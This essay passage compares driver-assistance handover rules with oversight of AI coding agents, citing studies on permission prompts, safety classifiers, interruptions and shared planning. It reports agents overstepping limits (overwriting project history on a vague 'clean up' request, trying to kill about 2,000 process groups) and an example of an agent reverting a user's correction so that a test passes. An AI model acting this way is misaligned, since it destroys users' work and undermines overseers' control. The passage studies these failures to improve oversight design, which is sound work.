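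Other provisions limit fights for control. If the driver rejects a manoeuvre that the car has announced, the car may not start it again unless circumstances change or a collision is imminent. The Birmingham software had no such rule and could keep switching for the same reason. The driver can also end a manoeuvre by steering against it. The original text also forbids assistance systems from turning off the car's emergency braking while they are active, as Uber's system did in Tempe.

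The 01 series allows a car to start manoeuvres itself only on motorways, and only while hands-on requests are active. The car must give the driver enough notice to understand the manoeuvre and reject it. The 2024 text specified three seconds' notice where possible. The new wording fits the purpose better because drivers need longer to understand complex traffic, but three seconds is easier for an inspector to check.

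The rules are about to loosen. GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026) records the adoption of a 02 series for Regulation No. 171 and of a new regulation on automated driving systems. Neither was in force in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) gave countries six months from 30 July to object to the new regulation. In *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), ETSC, a European road safety group, criticises the 02 series for allowing cars to overtake without the driver's confirmation, with the driver's hands off the wheel on motorways and on the wheel everywhere else.

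Governments also have doubts. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026) records that at a meeting in January 2026, China's representative asked what evidence showed that the earlier versions were safe enough. The chair of the drafting group replied that each version adds new uses rather than correcting safety problems in the last one. That doesn't answer the question, and the chair of the meeting then invited delegations to send safety data. Norway's representative worried that hands-off assistance was coming too close to automated driving. This concern is reasonable because drivers whose car steers, overtakes and lets them take their hands off the wheel have little left to do except watch for its mistakes.

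### What the safeguards cost

Strictly confirming the driver's attention before handing over control protects a driver who grabs the wheel by reflex, but it can also prolong a fight over control. Suppose a driver steers to avoid a motorcyclist whom the car hasn't detected. If the car has to confirm the driver's attention first, it keeps steering towards the motorcyclist while it checks. Confirmation should therefore apply when the car initiates the handover. A driver who steers firmly should get priority at once, even if the car hasn't finished checking.

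Automation that is easy to override can also be overridden by accident. Regulation No. 171 sets a maximum force for overriding the steering but no minimum, so a car that gives way to a light touch complies. Requiring more force wouldn't solve the problem. On Eastern 401, it took 67 to 89 newtons to release the autopilot's altitude hold, well above the 50-newton limit for cars, and the captain may still have released it by accident.

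It is better to let the driver take control easily without switching off the assistance. Regulation No. 171 allows assistance to stay active during an override as long as the driver's input has priority, which could prevent silent disengagements like Autopilot's. But this is optional, and automatic resumption can restart the conflict if the driver still wants something else. After the driver brakes, the 01 series allows assistance to resume by itself only if the car slowed by no more than 30 km/h in two seconds. Harder braking probably means the driver has seen something the car did not detect.

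Locking out inattentive drivers has drawbacks too. Under the 01 series, a car must disable assistance for at least 30 minutes after a single safe-stop response, or after at most two take-over alerts or three escalated requests caused by inattention. The lockout gives drivers a reason to pay attention, but it leaves the least attentive ones to drive without help. A driver who hasn't understood the lockout may also let go of the wheel and expect the car to steer.

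A safe stop is less dangerous than continuing at full speed unsupervised, but it can leave a stationary car on a fast road, the same hazard that the two Fords using BlueCruise failed to avoid. Pulling over to the hard shoulder reduces the danger but requires a lane change, which the car can make only if its sensors are good enough and the traffic leaves room.

The driver may also wake up halfway through the stop and seize the wheel without knowing why the car is braking or which way it is moving. The driver's steering may then be unreliable, even though the driver has good reason to want control. A spoken explanation and a gradual release of the steering would help, but a driver who is fully awake and sees a lorry approaching from behind can't wait for either.

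## Software agents that work alongside their user

An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it edit files, run commands, browse websites or send messages on a user's behalf. The user and agent mostly trade control. The user writes an instruction, the agent carries out a series of actions (a turn), and the user responds. But both can usually change the same files at any time, and neither meets the physical resistance that a driver does when a lane-keeping motor opposes their steering.

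A fight can start when a user corrects a price in a file that an agent has already read and is rewriting. The agent then saves a version based on the old copy, which erases the correction. The user restores it, but a test still checks for the old price, so the agent changes the price back to make the test pass. As with the Birmingham robot, the user and the agent each act sensibly on the information they have, and neither gains information by overriding the other.

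In a mutual ceding of control, the agent keeps working, but nobody makes sure the work is right. The software asks for permission and treats the answer as a safety check, but the user gives permission because the agent has done well so far. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of AI for *Looks Fine to Me*, and several described this. One didn't go through much of the agent's work "unless it is not working", and another watched YouTube while the agent ran. Some deliberately skipped checking when little was at stake, while others realised only afterwards that they hadn't checked.

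### What people approve

The best data on approval come from Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic. By default, it used to ask for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts but reject 39% of the agent's plans. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off.

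A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of commands if only 1 in 100 were objectionable. An experiment in the same article gives better evidence of how carefully people review commands. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. It also tested an automated classifier on the same commands. The next table combines the results, with some figures calculated by subtraction.

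| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89%. The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so having people like them approve every action as a second check would add very little.

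Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Habit is a plausible reason, though people who click quickly may also be more likely to reach 50 prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer whose files are at risk. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, which it used to justify making the classifier the default in August 2026. In the blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Willison (2026) agrees that constant approval requests don't keep people safe. He wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety results, however, and notes that the classifier still misses 11%.

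### Interruptions and experience

People can also supervise an agent by letting it run and stopping it when something looks wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that experienced users of Claude Code let it run more and also stop it more.

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent runs without manual approval | About 20% | Over 40% |
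| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% | About 9% |

Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approving each action to monitoring the agent and intervening when necessary. This fits the data, since someone who approves every step has little reason to interrupt. But experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more input, and people who are disappointed with the agent may stop using it before they become experienced.

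Users often interrupt an agent for reasons other than correcting it. When Anthropic had its own model sort the reasons, it found that users supplied missing context or corrections in 32% of interruptions, stepped in because the agent was slow or doing too much in 17%, and wanted to take the next step themselves in 7%.

Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions for *SWE-chat* from open-source developers who let a tool publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted 4.5% of turns and objected to the result after 45.7%, so most correction came after the agent had stopped.

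The agent asked for clarification in about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted it. Anthropic had found the reverse in its own data. The two groups of users differ, and the researchers may have counted questions differently, so it isn't clear whether the user or the agent usually stops the work first.

Baumann and colleagues also tracked the code that agents wrote and found that about 59% of it survived into the version the user saved to the project. Users deleted 30%, agents overwrote 8%, and users rewrote the remaining 3% or so by hand. Users thus rarely fix an agent's lines themselves, which should limit direct fights over the same text. But these shares don't measure how often an agent undid a user's correction.

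In 41% of sessions, the agent wrote nearly all the code that the user kept, a practice known as vibe coding. Users objected about as often in these sessions as in others. Yet an automated scanner found 0.47 new security weaknesses per 1,000 lines in vibe-coded work, compared with 0.15 when the user and agent both wrote code and 0.12 when only the user did. Perhaps this is because users object to faults they can see, and security weaknesses usually aren't visible in a running program.

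The comparison is shaky, though. The overall rate of 0.13 is possible only if vibe coding contributed at most about 6% of the lines. The human-only changes must therefore have been far larger, and any bulk additions of copied or generated files among them would have lowered the rate.

### What the logs can't show

A user who reads every line and finds nothing wrong leaves the same log as one who has stepped away. Logs also don't show whether the user should have interrupted a turn they let run, or whether a colleague reviewed the work later. Language models produced many of the labels. Anthropic checked some of its labels against internal data but, for privacy reasons, could not inspect the underlying sessions. Its model sometimes detected human involvement where there was none, so Anthropic's estimate that 73% of agents' actions have a human in the loop is probably too high.

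Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) also relies on labels of this kind, and covers about 400,000 sessions. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. A novice's instruction led to about five actions, and an expert's to about 12. Experts delegate more per instruction, but they also give the agent more precise directions, so delegating more does not necessarily mean ceding control.

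### Planning together, approving steps or letting the agent run

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether supervising an agent improves the result. In the experiment, 248 people used an agent for six simulated everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill and booking a flight. Some could edit the agent's plan, some could approve or change each action, some could do both, and some could do neither.

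| Who planned | Who controlled the execution | Plan quality (1 to 5) | Correct results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Agent | 3.8 | 54% |
| Agent | User approved or changed each step | 3.8 | 53% |
| Agent and user | Agent | 3.6 | 47% |
| Agent and user | User approved or changed each step | 3.7 | 56% |

The differences in correct results were not statistically reliable overall, but involving people had opposite effects on different tasks. When planning a trip, the agent often picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. Letting people approve steps raised the success rate from about 5% to 22%, because they could correct the choice. For setting an alarm, the agent's initial plan was perfect, and people who could edit it made it worse on average. When the agent then carried out the plan alone, correct results fell from 95% to 75%.

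Being involved also didn't help people judge when to trust the agent. On the three tasks with flawed plans, no more than 27% of people in any group judged correctly whether to trust the plan. Taking part in the planning made the work more demanding and frustrating. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, an outdated model, so the success rates are weak evidence about current agents. With a better agent, fewer plans would need correcting, and unnecessary edits could do relatively more harm.

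Nargund, Caetano and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Mode Switching in Human-AI Collaboration*, studied when people change how much they delegate. Eight chess players each played a game with an AI partner. Before every move, the player decided whether they or the AI would choose the type of piece, and the other then made the move. The players switched between these modes in 133 of 381 choices.

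Players switched control with the AI more often when a lot depended on the next move, and their gaze was more scattered before a switch. In interviews, they said they let the AI choose the piece when they faced too many options, and chose it themselves when they wanted to protect a valuable one. Moves after a switch were slightly worse, by about a tenth of a pawn. Difficult positions could have caused both the switches and the weaker moves, so this doesn't show that switching hurts play.

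Nargund and colleagues also trained a program to predict switches from gaze, facial expression and the state of the game. It was right 64.7% of the time. If the test data had the same mix of choices, a program that always predicted no switch would have been right about as often. An agent that changed its level of autonomy based on such predictions would often do so against the user's wishes.

In a controlled experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent that produced correct code, code with a hidden defect that passed the automatic checks, or code that visibly failed. Participants readily caught the visible failures. They often missed the hidden defects because they ran only generic checks or misread the evidence, yet they felt highly confident. An approval button can't fix this, since these participants looked at the work and still approved defective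 code.

Watching the agent live also has problems. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervised agents that operated websites while a split screen showed the agent's written plan and its actions. Dividing their attention made them less aware of manipulative page designs, such as hidden terms. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) likewise argues that showing users the agent's raw record of actions doesn't ensure effective oversight.

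### Preventing collisions over the same work

The simplest protection against simultaneous editing is for the agent to pause as soon as the user changes something it is working on. It should then read the new version and treat the change as an instruction. If it only paused, it would resume with the same outdated plan and the conflict would start again, as it did after the Birmingham software's short pauses.

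A lock prevents the collision by letting only one party edit a file or paragraph at a time. Like any rule that makes each side wait for the other to release control, it can stall the work. If the user locks a file and goes home, the agent can't finish, so the lock should expire or be easy to release. Giving the agent a separate copy and merging the two versions later lets the user and agent work at once, but postpones any disagreement until the merge. At a minimum, the agent's software should check before saving that the file hasn't changed since the agent read it.

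### Asking only about what can't be undone

Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of its agents' actions are irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If an agent asked for approval only for those, a job of 1,000 actions would need about eight prompts, few enough for a person to read each one properly. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that agents ask for confirmation before irreversible or ambiguous steps, and otherwise favor actions the user can reverse, such as saving a draft instead of sending it.

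Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a design in which the agent can edit files inside the project without any check, because the user can review the changes in version control. A classifier reviews riskier actions, such as most shell commands. If it blocks one, the agent has to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the software returns control to the user, so that the agent can't keep pushing against a refusal indefinitely.

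The classifier let through 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. In these cases it usually identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, when a user asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. Like people, software can mistake a loosely related approval for a check on the action itself.

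Whether an action is reversible also depends on when it is taken. Resetting a project to its last saved version is harmless if nothing has changed since, but otherwise it destroys the user's unsaved corrections. Anthropic now gives the classifier the project's current status before such a command runs.

An agent that asks only before irreversible steps can still leave users out of decisions they care about. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, the browsing agent Operator asked for confirmation before placing an order, but it chose among several suitable products without consulting users, which frustrated them. When it asked for confirmation, they could only accept its choice or start again. An agent should also ask when a decision is a matter of taste, or show its plan beforehand.

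### Recording who has committed to what

Mirsky and colleagues recommend that agent software record responsibilities and outstanding commitments as well as its past actions. In the example with the price, the agent would record that the user had set the price and that the agent must not change it without asking. When the test failed, the agent would have to report the disagreement instead of restoring the old value.

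The household robot in *Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) already works in a similar way. The robot and a person discuss who should do each step, and the software stores the person's requests as constraints on the plan. In trials with 18 people, this raised the success rate by 50% over a system that relied on a language model alone. If the constraints can't all be met, the software drops the most recent one and explains why. That would be a poor rule for a coding agent, because the latest request is often a correction.

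Mirsky and colleagues also think that rules for transferring control can carry over from robotics, but rules for software agents would also have to cover permissions, uncertain results and whether an action can be undone. *A Conceptual Framework for Shared Autonomy* (Shekhar, Jeanpierre and Mouaddib, 2026) proposes including the human's responsiveness in the plan, so that an agent could wait, ask or proceed as the person's attention declines. The short paper reports no experimental data.

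### Where the comparison with robots fails

A software agent can usually stop and wait for confirmation without danger, unlike a car on a motorway. Its user can also often reverse a bad edit, so designers can allow more experiments than they can in a vehicle.

Software can act faster than a person can follow. In Anthropic's data, an average instruction to Claude Code sets off about ten actions and 2,400 words of output. Reading that much takes ten minutes at 240 words per minute, while the median turn lasts about 45 seconds. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026) points out that these short, unpredictable waits leave users idle, whereas most oversight tools assume users have time for deliberate inspection. Longer runs leave users with more to catch up on. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, Claude Code works nine times as long between interruptions with the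 classifier as it did under the previous default.

A stop button is of little use if a single command can do the damage before anyone presses it, so such commands have to be checked before they run. In one incident at Anthropic, an agent tried to shut down processes across roughly 2,000 groups of running programs, and a classifier blocked it.

Undoing an action also depends on somebody noticing that it was wrong, and Dissanayake and colleagues' participants often failed to notice. The longer a defect goes unnoticed, the more work comes to depend on it. If the user has meanwhile edited the same file, restoring the earlier version removes those edits too.
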